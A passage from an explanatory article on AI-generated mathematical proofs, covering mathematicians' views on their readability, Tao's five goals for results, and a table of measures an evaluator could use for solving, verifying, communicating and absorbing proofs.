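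The people who gave these accounts have the expertise to judge a proof, and they agree with Buckmaster's verdict on his own paper. Their accounts don't show how AI papers compare with human ones on the same subject, which matters because mathematicians also write impenetrable papers. For instance, the proof of the stability of black holes by Klainerman and his colleagues is well over 2,000 pages long. Klainerman can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanisms.

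### The case for the results

OpenAI says it wants to give researchers tools that speed up discovery. It also tests its models on open problems, because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy for them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports hopes of faster progress in medicine and engineering. An engineer who needs to know whether a method works can use a correct answer without following the proof, so the first two of Tao's goals may be enough for her.

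AI-generated solutions can also prompt new ideas. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the result has already inspired further work. This is the company's own account, but readers can check whether later papers use the method or merely cite the result.

Klainerman condemned the October release but would welcome access to the model behind it. He would ask it to turn an approach into a complete proof, then look for the main ideas and develop them into a broader theory. AI already helps him understand papers and test examples. He is less impressed by the Navier–Stokes proof. He thinks it teaches little about real fluids because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical and probably unstable. A correct solution to a famous problem may therefore produce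 little of the understanding that people hoped for when they posed it.

The exposition may improve too. Tao expects AI systems to get considerably better at it. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases, and plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI-generated results. People edited one October paper, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. An evaluator could give some mathematicians the edited version and others the model's original, then test both groups on the main idea.

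### Which stages an evaluator could measure

Tao's five goals differ in how quickly and cheaply anyone can check them.

| Goal | What an evaluator could measure | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | Claimed solutions as a share of problems attempted | Wrong solutions |
| Verify | Share of solutions that pass Lean, after a person has checked that the formal theorem matches the original claim | Whether the written argument matches the code |
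| Communicate | Whether readers can explain the main idea, find the hardest step and say what fails if an assumption changes | Whether the result matters to anyone except the test-takers |
| Digest and accept | Independent talks, simpler proofs and later papers that use the method | Slow effects, and ideas that people use without citing |
| Absorb | Appearance in textbooks and courses, with a proof that students can follow | Most recent work, because this can take decades |

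Developers can easily train a system on the first two measures, because a computer can count solutions and run Lean millions of times. The last two depend on what other people do over years, so the results would arrive too late to train the system that produced the proof. Companies could also distort these measures by paying for talks or generating papers that cite one another.

Communication is the most promising place to add a new measure. A test with 20 readers takes days instead of decades, and it measures something close to what Thurston wanted. Testing every draft would be too expensive, but a company could test a random sample of papers before a large release. Each test should use new readers who don't know which system or person wrote the paper.

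Tao suggests a rule that is easier to apply: authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has accepted it. The rule would stop a company from publishing hundreds of proofs that none of its staff understand. Authors could still rehearse a talk written by an AI system, so the audience should spend part of the time asking what happens when an assumption changes.
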